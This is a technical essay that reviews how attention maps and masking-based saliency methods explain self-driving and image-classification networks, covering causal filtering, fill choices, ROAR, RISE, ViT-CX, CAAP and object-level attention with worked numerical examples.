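Kim and Canny conclude that filtering removes features that do not "significantly" affect the output, but they don't specify how large a significant effect is in either version of the paper. There has to be some threshold, because blacking out part of a frame will nearly always change a continuous output in some decimal place. The choice matters a lot. With the output test, the example gives these results:

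| Smallest change that counts as an effect | Blobs kept | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 degrees | All five | 0% |
| 0.5 degrees | Lane line, shadow, car ahead | 40% |
| 2 degrees | Lane line | 80% |

Without knowing the threshold, readers can't use the published shares as a benchmark for other networks. The shares are still informative about this network if the threshold was sensible, but readers can't check whether it was. Reporting the spurious share for a range of thresholds would have helped, and it requires no further runs of the network once the effects are known.

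### Whether the filtered maps are more accurate

Kim and Canny claim that filtering makes the maps more accurate as well as simpler, and support this with example pictures. A similar claim appears in the abstract of *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, a later Berkeley dissertation with a chapter on the method. The filtered maps are clearly simpler, but their accuracy is harder to judge because the only evidence that a removed blob was irrelevant is the same test used to remove it.

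Kim and colleagues argue that the regions left after filtering necessarily have a causal effect on the controller. This is right under both criteria, at least for the mask used and the frame tested. The deleted blobs could still matter, because two lane lines that carry the same information can each look dispensable when the other remains visible. Kim and colleagues called causal filtering desirable for their 2018 network too, but left it for future work.

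An independent check would need a network whose cues are known in some other way, as in the Atari games where de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action on the screen. Kim and Canny didn't have such a network, and they didn't test whether people who see the filtered maps predict the car's behaviour better than people who see the raw ones.

They suggest comparing the filtered regions with where human drivers look. This would mostly measure how human-like the network is, because a filtered map could differ from a driver's gaze and still accurately show what the network relies on. Gaze is an incomplete record even of what humans use. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite evidence that experienced drivers can stay in their lane with peripheral vision alone, and describe accidents in which a driver looked towards an approaching motorcycle but failed to see it.

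### The cost in forward passes

Causal filtering needs one forward pass (one run of the network on one input) for the unmasked frame and one for each blob, so the example takes six. At 20 frames per second, that is 120 passes per second instead of 20. Sampling and clustering take additional time. The masked versions of a frame don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run them together. Masking each blob throughout a 20-frame sequence also takes 120 passes, because the network runs on all 20 frames six times.

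Kim and Canny point out that masking features instead of pixels would take less computation, because the convolutional layers would run only once per frame and only the layers after them would run again for each blob. But they object that the feature grid is coarse, which makes it hard to separate one attended object from another, such as a car from a lane marking.

Even with pixel masks, causal filtering takes only six passes per frame, while sliding a square over all 200 grid positions, in the style of Zeiler and Fergus, would take 201. Causal filtering tests only the regions shortlisted by the attention map, so the shortlist has to include every region that affects the output. Kim and colleagues assume it does, writing that areas outside the attended region cannot affect the output. But softmax gives every cell some weight. The 20 stray particles in the example stand for 4% of the attention,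 and the procedure never masks the places where they fell. If something in one of those places has a large effect despite its low weight, like the lane line in the toy network, the filter cannot restore it to the map.

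## Choosing how to remove a region and how to measure the effect

The result of causal filtering depends on what replaces a masked region, how the blobs are grouped and how large a change must be to count as an effect. Most research on these choices uses image classifiers, so its numbers apply only roughly to steering.

### What to put in the region's place

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so removing a region means replacing its pixels with others. The resulting image may look unlike anything in the training data. The measured effect then combines the loss of the region's content with the network's response to the replacement pixels.

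*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the fill itself can lower a model's accuracy. ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour reduced accuracy to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so missing information can't explain most of the original drop.

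Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out a random half of an image's 16-by-16-pixel patches, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Removing the least relevant patches first also changed the predictions quickly. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

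The fill can also hide an effect. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph that a classifier labelled "goldfish" with probability 0.998. Blacking out the fish only lowered the probability to 0.973, because the black area had the shape of a goldfish. Adding faint random noise to the hidden area brought it down to 0.005. Someone who tested only plain black would have concluded that the goldfish hardly mattered. A tight black mask over a car could make a test of a driving model misleading in the same way.

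There is no agreed best fill. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends blurring or inpainting, in which a program paints plausible content into the hole. Each option has a weakness when the region is a lane line:

| Fill | What may remain of the line | What the fill may add |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Its outline, if the mask fits tightly | A dark shape with sharp edges |
| Average colour | Its outline | A flat patch, usually with softer edges |
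| Blur | Its rough position and brightness | A smooth area in a sharp picture |
| Inpainting | The whole line, if the program continues it across the gap | Invented detail |

Inpainting with plain road surface seems the best choice here, since it shows the network a road that could exist. In a simulator, an experimenter can instead re-render the scene without the object.

The choice of fill can matter as much as the choice of region. Jain and colleagues applied LIME, a method that scores regions by switching them on and off, with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top regions found with any two colours overlapped little more than two random lists would. Anyone who uses causal filtering on a convolutional network should therefore repeat it with at least one other fill and be suspicious of blobs that pass with only one.

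### Retraining, or leaving tokens out

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test of saliency methods. They rank the pixels of every image by a method's saliency scores, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. Three common gradient-based methods did worse than a random ranking, although they had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better than random.

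Retraining makes the fill familiar, but the network being tested is no longer the original one. If the lane lines are missing from every training image, a new steering network may learn to follow the kerb. Good steering would then show that the kerb carries enough information, but it would be little evidence of whether the original network used the lines. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered.

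The scores also have problems. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes ROAD, a successor to ROAR that followed criticism of filling every removed region with a fixed value. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version revised for a 2026 workshop, reports that a map's blurriness biases both ROAR and ROAD scores. That would complicate any comparison of attention maps with other saliency maps, since people usually enlarge and blur attention maps before displaying them.

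Jain and colleagues tried a form of retraining that takes less computation, removing random patches from the images during a network's normal training. After they trained ResNet-50 with half the patches removed, masking patches changed its predictions much less often. A steering network could be trained this way from the start, so that the network being tested is also the one that drives. The masks might change which cues it learns to use, but the test would at least measure its reliance on those cues.

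With a vision transformer, an experimenter can remove parts of an image without painting anything over them. The model cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a feature vector that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers work on a set of tokens, so the experimenter can leave some out. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer, ViT-S, kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing. By itself, this could mean either that the network is robust or that the patches are redundant.

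A further test by Jain and colleagues is more convincing. They removed the regions ranked highest by four LIME explanations: one made for the network itself, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for the other type of network, and a random one. On ResNet-50, where they blacked out patches, the answers changed at about the same rate for all four. On ViT-S, where they removed tokens, the answers changed fastest with the network's own explanation and very little with the random one. Of the two methods, only removing tokens could distinguish regions that mattered from regions that didn't.

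*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the same property to look for spurious cues. It shows masked images that vision transformers still classify correctly and ResNet-50 misclassifies. These are individual examples, so they add little to the earlier measurements. Kim and Canny's network can't use this option because its convolutional layers, which run before the attention layer, need the whole grid.

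### Two lane lines that carry the same information

Redundancy is a problem even with a perfect fill. Suppose a network steers 4 degrees to the left on a bend if it can see at least one of two lane lines, and 0 degrees if it sees neither. Hiding either line alone doesn't change the steering, but hiding both changes it by 4 degrees. Masking one line at a time therefore removes both from the map, although together they determine the steering.

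Deleting a region tests whether it is necessary for the output, given everything else in the image. Keeping only that region and hiding the rest tests whether it is sufficient. In the example, neither line is necessary and each is sufficient. The results are reversed for a network that needs both lines, for instance to find the middle of the lane, and steers straight ahead if either is missing:

| Test of the left line | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
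|---|---|---|
| Change when only this line is hidden | 0° | 4° |
| Steering when only this line is visible | 4° | 0° |
| Change when both lines are hidden | 4° | 4° |
| Shapley value | 2° | 2° |

The sufficiency test finds redundant evidence but misses evidence that works only in combination, so it is best to run both tests. It is also harder to run without the fill affecting the result, because the fill covers nearly the whole image. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that a patch alone in a blank image can't play the role it has in the full image.

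Photographs often contain redundant cues. Xie and colleagues multiplied ImageNet images by sets of masks that each let through different parts. For about 21% of the images, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 gave the correct class an average probability above 0.9 across the masks, so nearly any of the partial views was enough. I know of no comparable figure for driving, but a road with two lane lines, a kerb and a car ahead has plenty of duplicate cues.

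### Pairs, Shapley values and random masks

One remedy is to hide regions in groups. Five blobs form 10 pairs, so testing every single blob and every pair takes 16 runs of the network, including the unmasked one. Testing pairs finds the two lane lines but misses a set of three cues that can each replace the others. The number of runs grows quickly with larger groups.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for every combination of regions. The method starts with every region hidden, reveals them one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the output. A region's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If either lane line is enough, the left line adds 4 degrees when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages 2. If both are needed, it adds 0 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, which also averages 2. Both lines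 get credit in both cases, but their Shapley values don't show whether the lines are redundant or work together.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every combination of visible regions, which takes 32 runs for five regions but more than a million for 20. Xie and colleagues describe ViT Shapley, which trains a second network to estimate the values. They point out that its inventors tested it only on small datasets because the training takes so much computation, and that the second network is itself a black box.

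*RISE* (2018) instead runs the network on many randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies in which that pixel is visible. Suppose each lane line is visible in a random half of the copies, and the network steers 4 degrees if either line is visible and 0 degrees if neither is. The average steering is then 4 degrees when the left line is visible and 2 degrees when it is hidden. For a tree with no influence, the average is 3 degrees either way. Each lane line therefore scores higher than the tree, whereas masking one line at a time would not change the steering.

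Random masks need many runs to produce stable averages. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, 5,000 random masks took about 78 seconds per image.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* also introduced two scores for comparing saliency maps. For the deletion score, the experimenter removes pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the probability of the class after each step. If the map is good, the probability falls early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, the experimenter starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

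Deletion removes regions cumulatively, so it can detect redundancy that single masks miss. For example, two maps might rank the regions of a scene with a tree for the earlier network, for which either lane line is enough. Map A ranks the left line first, then the right line, then the tree. Map B ranks the tree second, between the two lines.

| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering during deletion | 4°, 4°, 0°, 0° | 4°, 4°, 4°, 0° |
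| Average (lower is better) | 2° | 3° |
| Steering during insertion | 0°, 4°, 4°, 4° | 0°, 4°, 4°, 4° |
| Average (higher is better) | 3° | 3° |

Map A scores better on the deletion test because it ranks both lines above the tree. The insertion test can't distinguish between the maps, because restoring one line is enough to restore the steering.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, and uses this to explain why RISE does especially well on insertion. The paper treats deletion as preferable because its first steps stay close to a real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. This is reasonable, though the later steps of deletion are just as artificial. Both scores also depend on what fills the removed region, so both are subject to missingness bias.

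For steering, the curve should instead show how far the output is from its unmasked value. A class probability of zero means that the network found no evidence for the class, but a steering angle of zero is a normal command to drive straight. The distance from the unmasked value rises during deletion.

### Masking with ViT-CX

ViT-CX, the method by Xie and colleagues, is a way to get by with far fewer masks. It takes the patch features from a late layer of a vision transformer and turns each of their 768 dimensions into a mask over the image. Many of these masks are nearly identical, so it merges similar ones, which leaves 63 on average for ViT-B/16. It multiplies the image by each mask M, adds faint noise ε to the hidden parts, and scores the mask as

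s = f(masked image + ε) + [f(image) − f(image + ε)]

where f is the probability of the class. The bracket corrects for any harm done by the noise itself. For the mask that hid the goldfish, the score is 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012, down from 0.973 without the noise. A pixel's saliency is the average score of the masks that let it through, weighted by how much of it they let through.

On 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-B/16, ViT-CX had a deletion score of 0.161 and an insertion score of 0.620. RISE had 0.234 and 0.581, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, had 0.251 and 0.517. On another transformer, DeiT-B, leaving out the noise correction worsened the deletion score from 0.211 to 0.281 and the insertion score from 0.802 to 0.742. Each image took about one second, which is fast enough for research but far too slow for 20 frames per second.

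### Changing the network's internal state with CAAP

CAAP, the method in Izadi and colleagues' 2026 paper, intervenes inside the network. It uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another:

1. Run the transformer on the photograph and on a plain white image, and save the internal activations of both runs.
2. Choose a patch. In the white image's run, replace the activations of that patch and its eight neighbours with those from the photograph, throughout the first two thirds of the layers.
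3. Let the network finish, and use the resulting class score as the patch's saliency.
4. Repeat this for every patch.

This tests sufficiency, but the patch's features also include information from the rest of the photograph. Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds of the layers because later layers mix in more of the background. The method still can't show that a patch's own pixels matter, since the patch's features may describe something next to it. In their tests, replacing the white image with a black, average-coloured or noisy one had little effect on the deletion and insertion scores.

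The table compares CAAP with other methods on four large transformers. Each score is insertion minus deletion in percentage points, so higher is better. The row for plain insertion, which puts one patch and its neighbours into a blank image, is recalculated from the separate insertion and deletion scores.

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −11.6 | 4.8 | 10.9 | −5.5 |
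| Plain deletion of patches | 10.9 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Plain insertion of patches | 13.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| ViT-CX | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

CAAP beats these methods on all four networks, though Libra IxG+, a gradient-based method, beat it on DeiT3-L/16 with 35.8. Attention rollout does worst on every network. The recalculated row matters because the differences Izadi and colleagues print for plain insertion (10.6, 14.9, 19.6 and 22.2) don't match their insertion and deletion scores. If the separate scores are right, CAAP's lead over plain insertion on DeiT3-L/16 is about 2 points instead of 11.

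On four convolutional classifiers, CAAP led plain deletion by only 0.2 to 2.2 points. This suggests that internal interventions may offer little advantage for a convolutional steering network. But the scores come from masking pixels, and a convolutional network's confidence may drop sharply under almost any mask. That would lower every method's deletion score and make the methods look better than they are.

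### A threshold from random masks

Hooker and colleagues compared every saliency method with a random ranking, and the same idea can supply the threshold that Kim and Canny left out. A blob should count as having an effect only if masking it changes the output more than masking a random region of the same size usually does. One way to test this is:

1. Choose the fill and the measure of effect before looking at any results.
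2. Mask the blob and record the change in steering.
3. Move the same mask, without changing its shape, to 99 random positions at a similar height in the frame, and record the change each time.
4. Count the random masks that changed the steering at least as much as the blob's mask did. Add one and divide by 100.
5. Keep the blob if the result is 0.05 or less.

In the earlier invented example, masking the car ahead changed the steering by 1.2 degrees and masking the shadow changed it by 1.5. Suppose 12 of the car's 99 random masks change the steering by at least 1.2 degrees, and 2 of the shadow's 99 change it by at least 1.5. The p-values are then 0.13 for the car and 0.03 for the shadow, so the shadow stays on the map and the car is removed, although both passed the fixed threshold of 0.5 degrees.

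*Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that scattered holes can disturb a network more than a compact one, so the random masks should keep the blob's shape. They should also be at a similar height in the image, because harmless patches of sky would make the threshold too low. Some masks will land on the lane line and raise the threshold, but excluding the map's bright areas to prevent this would assume that the map is right. Oh and Lee found that one driving model changed its decision about equally often whatever they masked. In this test, that model would show no consistent difference between hazards and random regions.

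The procedure adds 99 runs per blob, or 495 for the five in the example, so a car would need thresholds computed in advance for different mask sizes. About 5% of blobs that matter no more than a random region will still pass. A blob can also pass with an effect too small to matter for driving, so the size of the effect should also be reported. For the car described earlier, a steering-wheel error of 0.5 degrees causes about 40 centimetres of sideways drift over 60 metres.

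Removing either of the two redundant lane lines on its own has an effect of exactly 0 degrees, so any threshold above zero filters out both. They need to be removed together, and the effect compared with that of pairs of random masks with the same two shapes.

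## Attention over detected objects in driving networks

Causal filtering has to divide a smooth attention map into blobs before it can test anything, and the boundaries depend on the blur, the clustering radius and randomly sampled points. Object-level attention, which some papers call instance-level attention, avoids this step by assigning weights to detected objects instead of grid cells. In *Deep Object-Centric Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2018) built driving networks of this kind and compared them with networks that had pixel-level attention or none. The object-level networks drove better in simulated city traffic, but it is less clear how far their attention weights explain their driving.

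### Why an object is easier to read than a blob

In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why ordinary attention maps are vague. The weights come from the last convolutional layer, whose grid is coarse, and enlarging them with a Gaussian kernel blurs the details. Jinkyu Kim also built the 2017 steering network, so this criticism applies to his own earlier maps.

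A bright patch on an attention map might cover the rear of a car, part of the lane line and a strip of kerb, and the map doesn't show which of them attracted the weight. A detected object has an outline and a class, so an engineer can report, for example, that the car ahead has a weight of 0.56 and the pedestrian at the kerb 0.21. Objects also suit interventions, because removing a parked car leaves a normal street scene, while masking a patch that covers half a car and half a lane line does not.

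Attention over detected objects makes the map easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful to what the network relies on. A network can put a large weight on a neatly outlined car even when its output barely depends on that car.

### From a camera frame to an action

In the version of the network that Wang and colleagues call sparse, one frame goes through these steps:

1. A 34-layer convolutional network turns the frame into a grid of feature vectors. Averaging over the whole grid gives a single vector G, the whole-image features.
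2. A separate detector, pre-trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called MSCOCO, draws a box around each vehicle and pedestrian.
3. RoI pooling (RoI stands for region of interest) extracts a list of features fᵢ for each box i from the feature grid. The list has the same length for every box.
4. The selector, a small network, gives each object a score for its relevance to the driving task.
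5. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the network multiplies each fᵢ by its weight.
6. The network keeps the k = 5 objects with the highest weights and discards the rest.
7. It either adds up the five weighted lists or joins them end to end, starting with the largest weight.
8. A linear policy layer receives the result together with G and chooses one of nine actions: left, straight or right, each combined with fast, slow or stop.

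The selector and the policy learn together from the same recorded driving, without labels for which objects matter. An object therefore gets a high score if passing on its features helps predict what the expert driver did.

RoI pooling is needed because objects fill boxes of different sizes, while the selector and the policy layer take inputs of a fixed length. RoI pooling divides each box into a small, fixed number of cells and keeps one value per feature channel in each cell. Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, use 4 by 4 cells and keep the maximum in each. Suppose a nearby car's box covers 12 by 8 locations of a feature grid with 64 channels. Each cell then covers 3 by 2 locations, and pooling keeps the largest of the six values in each channel, which makes 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers for the box. A distant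 car whose box covers only 4 by 4 locations also gets 1,024 numbers.

The pooled list doesn't record where the box was or how large it was, although both are important clues to distance. Some of this information survives because the features at each location draw on the surrounding image, as they did in Kim and Canny's network. But this also means that a car's features partly describe the road around it.

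Wang and colleagues write that the selector receives both the object's features and the whole-image features, so that an object's relevance can depend on the scene. But their implementation details describe the selector as a linear mapping. A linear score has the form p·fᵢ + q·G, where training fixes the multipliers p and q. The term q·G is the same for every object in the frame, and adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. So if the selector really is linear, the whole-image features can't affect how it ranks objects. It couldn't learn to favour pedestrians at a crossing and cars on a motorway, except to the extent that an object's own features reflect its surroundings.

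### Six objects, five places

This invented scene has six detected objects:

| Object | Score | Attention weight | Kept by top 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 2 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 1 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Oncoming car | 0.5 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Parked car | 0 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Van in a side street | −1 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Distant pedestrian | −2 | 0.01 | No |

The exponentials of the scores add up to 13.26, and the exponential for the car ahead is 7.39, so its weight is 0.56. Its score is twice the kerbside pedestrian's, but its weight is 2.7 times as large, because the ratio of two softmax weights depends on the difference between their scores.

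If the network adds up the features, discarding the distant pedestrian barely matters, because only a hundredth of that object's features would have gone into the sum. Much more is lost at a crowded crossing. Twenty objects with equal scores get 0.05 each, so the five that remain carry only a quarter of the attention. Wang and colleagues' pseudo-code doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so the object part of the policy layer's input gets weaker as more objects share the attention. This is a drawback in scenes full of pedestrians.

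If the detector finds only one car, softmax gives it a weight of 1, even if the car is parked behind a fence. The weights only compare objects within a frame, so a high weight doesn't mean that an object matters.

### Three design choices

Wang and colleagues organise their networks by three choices. The first is whether attention goes to a continuous map, as in Kim and Canny's pixel-level attention, or to discrete objects. Discrete objects let a network reason about individual cars at an intersection instead of a general amount of "car" in the picture, but they leave out anything the detector misses or wasn't built to find.

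The second choice is whether the network uses all detected objects (dense) or only the top few (sparse). Wang and colleagues argue for sparsity, saying that cars far away or beyond a median strip may distract the policy.

The third choice is whether to sum or concatenate the objects' features. A sum works for any number of objects in any order, but it doesn't preserve how many there are. Three identical cars with weights of one third each give the same sum as one such car with a weight of 1. Concatenation (joining the lists end to end) keeps the objects' features separate, but their order depends on the objects' scores. If the pedestrian's score rises above the car's, their features swap places in the list, and the policy layer applies different multipliers to each. In Kim and Canny's flattened list, by contrast, each place always corresponds to the same part of the image.

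Wang and colleagues tested six networks:

| Network | Attention over | Objects used | Features combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | – | Averaging over the image |
| Pixel attention | Grid cells | – | Weighted averaging |
| Dense object | Detected boxes | All | Weighted sum |
| Heuristic selector | Detected boxes | Top 5 by box size | Weighted sum |
| Sparse object | Detected boxes | Top 5 by learned score | Weighted sum |
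| Sparse object concat | Detected boxes | Top 5 by learned score | Concatenation |

### Driving in a video game

Kim and Canny measured errors only on recordings, but Wang and colleagues also let their networks drive, in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The game's navigation system served as the expert driver and produced 1.6 million training frames. Every 30 seconds, the researchers added noise to its controls so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes. They then deleted the noisy frames so that the networks wouldn't copy the mistakes. Training on recoveries addresses the drift that Bojarski and colleagues had warned about.

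Each network then drove at eight locations it had not seen in training, two on highways and six at urban intersections. It made ten runs of ten minutes at each location. No vehicle went faster than 20 km/h. When the car crashed or got stuck, the game's own driver took over for at least 15 seconds. Wang and colleagues counted collisions and interventions per 100 metres and measured the distance between interventions.

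The results appear only in plots, without exact values. In the city, the object networks consistently did better than both the baseline and pixel attention, and the sparse ones did best overall. On the highway, all the attention networks did well, and pixel attention drove slightly farther between interventions. Collisions caused almost all the interventions on the highway, while in the city the cars often got stuck at intersections.

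The object networks have an advantage in this comparison because they receive boxes from a detector trained on many labelled photographs, while the baseline does not. Their better results could come from having the locations of cars and pedestrians, with the attention weights adding little. The heuristic selector is a better control because it uses the same boxes but ranks them by size, on the assumption that large objects are close. The learned selector did as well or better on every measure, so its scores seem to carry some useful information beyond size. Replacing the detected boxes with perfect ones from the game made little difference.

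Wang and colleagues offer selected frames as evidence that the attention weights explain the networks' actions. In two of them, the pixel-attention network gives pedestrians little weight and accelerates towards them, while the object network gives them high weight and slows down. The weights fit the actions well in these frames, but a few selected examples can't show how often they do.

Distance seems to have been an important omission from the object features. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the same group estimated each object's distance, size and heading and drew all the objects on an overhead map. In a nearly identical test, a network that used this map with the camera image had less than half as many collisions as earlier detection-based methods.

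### Predicting recorded driving

The second evaluation used dashcam footage from the Berkeley DeepDrive Video dataset, with 2.2 million frames for training and 200,000 for testing. The networks predicted the human driver's future speed and turning rate, with 30 possible values for each (900 combinations). The table shows the error for networks trained on different shares of the data.

| Share of the data | Baseline | Pixel attention | Dense object | Heuristic selector | Sparse object | Sparse object concat |
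|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.52 | 2.70 | 2.34 | 2.48 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| 10% | 2.40 | 2.33 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| 25% | 2.29 | 2.15 | 2.07 | 2.31 | 2.19 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 1.93 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.01 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.82 |

These numbers, which Wang and colleagues call perplexities, are actually values of the softmax loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 2.52 corresponds to a typical probability of 8% for the right combination, and 2.31 to about 10%. Giving all 900 combinations equal probability would produce a loss of 6.80.

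They write that the sparse networks perform best when trained on 5% to 50% of the data. This is true only if the two sparse networks count as one family, because neither has the lowest loss at all four training sizes in that range. The summing version has the lowest loss at 5% and 10%, but at 25% its loss is higher than that of the dense network and of pixel attention, and at 50% it is 0.13 higher than the baseline's. The concatenating version has the lowest loss at 25% and 50%, but a higher loss than the dense network at 5% and 10%.

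The better sparse network also beats the best other network by only 0.03, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01 in the four rows. The summing network got worse by 0.03 when its training data doubled from 50% to 100%, which suggests that differences this small may be noise. The advantage of using objects at all is much clearer when there is little data. With 5% of the training data, the summing network's loss is 0.21 below the baseline's and 0.39 below pixel attention's.

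With all the data, the order reverses. The summing network has a loss of 2.10, against 1.80 for the baseline and 1.84 for pixel attention. This is odd, because the policy layer also receives the whole-image features and could match the baseline by setting its multipliers for the object features to zero. The higher loss therefore looks more like a training problem than a lack of information. Concatenating instead of summing lowers the loss to 1.82, close to the baseline.

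One plausible reading is that guiding a network's attention spares it from learning where to look from examples alone, which helps most when examples are scarce. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report a similar result. They optimised a driving network's attention maps directly during training, and the network learned more from the same data, most noticeably when there was little data.

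A low loss doesn't guarantee good driving, as the earlier example of the car's past path showed. The group makes this point in the plan-view paper and also notes that a high loss is a sign of a poor fit.

### The path around the selector

The detector in Wang and colleagues' network finds only vehicles and pedestrians, so the selector can't give weight to a traffic light, a stop sign or a lane line. The map therefore can't show that the network relied on one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a more general detector. They did not evaluate whether the networks follow the rules of the road.

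The detected objects leave out so much of the scene that the policy layer needs the whole-image features for information about the road. In the plan-view experiments, networks given only the map of vehicles and pedestrians had losses of 1.38 to 1.52, compared with about 0.97 to 0.99 with the camera image. The group was unable to test how the map-only networks drove.

The whole-image features therefore form a bypass path, which lets input information reach the output without passing through the attention weights. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) object that an explanation based on the attention may then no longer match the causal relationship between the network's input and its behavior. They don't measure this problem in Wang and colleagues' network, but they designed their own network to narrow the path.

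The objection applies even to objects that the top-5 rule discards. The distant pedestrian in the example has no place in the object list, but those pixels still contribute to G. Since the policy layer is linear, the score for an action such as "stop" in the summing version is

score = v·G + u·(a₁f₁ + … + a₅f₅) + b

where u and v are fixed multipliers and b is a constant. Suppose the whole-image part, v·G, contributes 3.0 and the pedestrian at the kerb contributes 0.7 through the object part. Deleting the pedestrian from the object list, with the other weights held fixed, lowers the score by 0.7. Painting the pedestrian out of the frame also changes G. If that reduces the whole-image part to 1.0, the total effect is 2.7, of which about three quarters went through the bypass path.

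Wang and colleagues could have made both measurements with their trained networks, but their paper reports no removal test of the selector's scores. Researchers later removed objects from the input of PlanT, a planner that receives the scene as a list of objects.

The best available evidence on the size of the bypass comes from a close successor, *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Xu, Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict which of four actions are possible in a busy street scene and which reasons apply from a fixed list of 21. Its selector, like the earlier one, scores detected objects using whole-image features, but it has three convolutional layers instead of one linear mapping, so those features can affect the ranking. The selector keeps ten objects and passes them on together with the whole-image features.

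They also trained versions of the network with parts missing. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if the network finds most of the possible actions and adds few wrong ones.

| What the network uses | Forward | Stop or slow | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.760 | 0.649 | 0.413 | 0.473 | 0.574 |
| Whole-image features only | 0.820 | 0.777 | 0.499 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
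| Whole image and ten random objects | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.499 | 0.637 | 0.685 |
| Whole image and ten selected objects | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.718 |

Choosing the objects well improves the average by 0.033 over choosing them at random, and nearly all of that comes from left turns and lane changes. For stopping, selected objects add only 0.003, which is surprising because stopping for a pedestrian or a car is the standard example of an action that an object causes. A network with no selector predicts "stop" almost as well, so when a network highlights a pedestrian and predicts "stop", the pedestrian may not be the reason, although an observer would probably assume it was.

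The comparison uses separately trained networks, so it has the same weakness as retraining tests of saliency maps. It shows that the selected objects are hardly necessary for learning when to stop, but the full network might still use them.

Yiran Xu and colleagues also compare their network with Wang and colleagues' design, which they wrongly describe as using no global features. Wang and colleagues feed whole-image features to the policy layer. In the comparison, which averages F1 slightly differently, the earlier design scores 0.711 and the new one 0.734. The objects-only version of the new network scores 0.605 on that measure, so the version of the earlier design that Xu and colleagues ran probably had whole-image features too.

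### Fixed boxes instead of detected objects

In 2020, Cultrera and colleagues built a driving network that doesn't use an object detector. It lays the same 48 overlapping boxes over every image, pools the features in each box, and predicts a steering angle from their attention-weighted sum. Even the smallest boxes cover an eighth of the image, so the attention is over regions rather than objects, and the reader still has to work out which object in a box mattered. The network has a separate attention layer for each of four navigation commands, such as "turn left", so the same scene produces a different map for each command.

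They describe their network as the first to learn attention explicitly for autonomous driving, but Wang and colleagues had already trained a selector and a pixel-attention layer jointly with the policy.

On a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, the network completed 84% of its trips on average, compared with 69% for a version without attention. The table shows both networks' results for each task, averaged over two towns and two sets of weather conditions.

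| Task | With attention | Without attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 99.8% | 96.5% | 3.3 |
| One turn | 90.5% | 69.0% | 21.5 |
| Several turns | 75.8% | 58.3% | 17.5 |
| Several turns, with traffic | 69.3% | 51.3% | 18.0 |

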